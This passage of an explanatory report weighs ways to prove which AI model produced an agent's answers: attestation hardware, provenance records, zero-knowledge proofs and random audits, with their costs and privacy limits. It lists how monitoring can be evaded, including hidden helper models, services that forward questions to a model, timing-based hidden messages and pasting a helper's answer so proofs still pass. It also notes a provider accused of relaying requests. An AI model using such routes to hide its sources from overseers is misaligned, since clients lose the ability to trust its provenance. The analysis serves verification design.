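- The measured software could include a second model or a collection of stored answers, so someone has to inspect the software as well as compare its hash.
- The agent could start with saved notes that contain a helper's answer from the day before. The client would have to supply the starting files or require a record of where they came from.
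- A permitted service could use a model internally. A search service that forwards hard questions to a language model would appear in the log only as a search.
- An employee of the vendor could copy an answer from another model and type it in.

The search service could provide its own attestation, but it may depend on other services. At some point the client has to accept a service without proof, perhaps because it is too simple to hide a model or because the client runs it. Even fully recorded traffic can carry hidden messages, for example in the timing of packets. A vendor can therefore realistically prove, at most, that no unlisted model contributed through the monitored connections after a stated starting point.

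### What is available now?

OAuth is in everyday use for single-step permissions. SPIFFE is also in production, and Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses it with OAuth and related standards. A draft that would extend these standards to agents was much less advanced in April 2026, when its security section still contained only a placeholder.

Nvidia sells protected hardware in its Hopper and Blackwell processors, and some live services rely on attestation. Since 2024, for example, Apple has used it in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers whose attestation shows they are running software from a public list. Apple built this to protect users' privacy, but a provider could use the same approach to show which model is running.

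Zero-knowledge proofs are at an earlier stage. FlashProve is an open-source prototype that Anthropic calls "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Sable's code is also public. According to noze, Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 to sell such proofs. The company described its published speeds as alpha results and limited inputs to 16,000 tokens.

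Mishra and Sharad's gateway, Ibrahim and Li's permission system, and Baxi's certificates are research proposals. Ibrahim and Li measured how much their system slows permission checks, but only on artificial data. None of them would reveal a helper that the agent reached through an unmonitored connection.

### Is the proof worth what it costs?

More complete records expose more information. A complete provenance record for the payments agent would contain the company's source code and perhaps its customers' data. Recording hashes instead of text helps, but short answers are easy to guess. If an entry contains the hash of either "yes" or "no", anyone can compute both hashes and see which matches. Adding a long random value to each answer before hashing it prevents this.

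Even records without content show which companies work together and how often. Otsuka and colleagues describe a conflict between investigation, which requires connecting events across agents and over time, and privacy, which depends on keeping those events separate. They found no framework that supports both.

Vendors also have a reason to keep their helpers secret, since the choice of helpers can be part of what makes a product good. But attestation requires someone to inspect the software it measures. A vendor could show its code and its list of helpers to an independent auditor, who would publish the approved hash and confirm that the product uses no models outside the list. Clients would then learn whether the vendor kept to its list without seeing it. This would satisfy a client who wants assurance about data handling, but not an evaluator who needs to know which model did the scored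 work.

Attestation adds little cost or delay if the 2.9% loss of throughput holds for larger models, but forging a report may also be cheap for a provider with access to the machine. Proving every answer at 41 to 95 times the cost of producing it would be hard to justify for routine bug fixes. Random audits cost less. Suppose a vendor commits to 1,000 answers, 100 of them written by another model, and the client then picks 50 at random for proof. The client has a more than 99% chance of picking at least one of the 100. If each proof costs 50 times as much as producing the answer, the audit adds two and a half times the cost of producing all 1,000 answers.

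Such an audit would work well against a provider accused of relaying requests, as Moonshot is, because the provider could not produce valid proofs for answers that Claude wrote. It would not detect an agent that pastes a helper's answer into its own model's input, since all 50 proofs would pass. To detect that, the client would do better to spend the money on monitoring the agent's connections.
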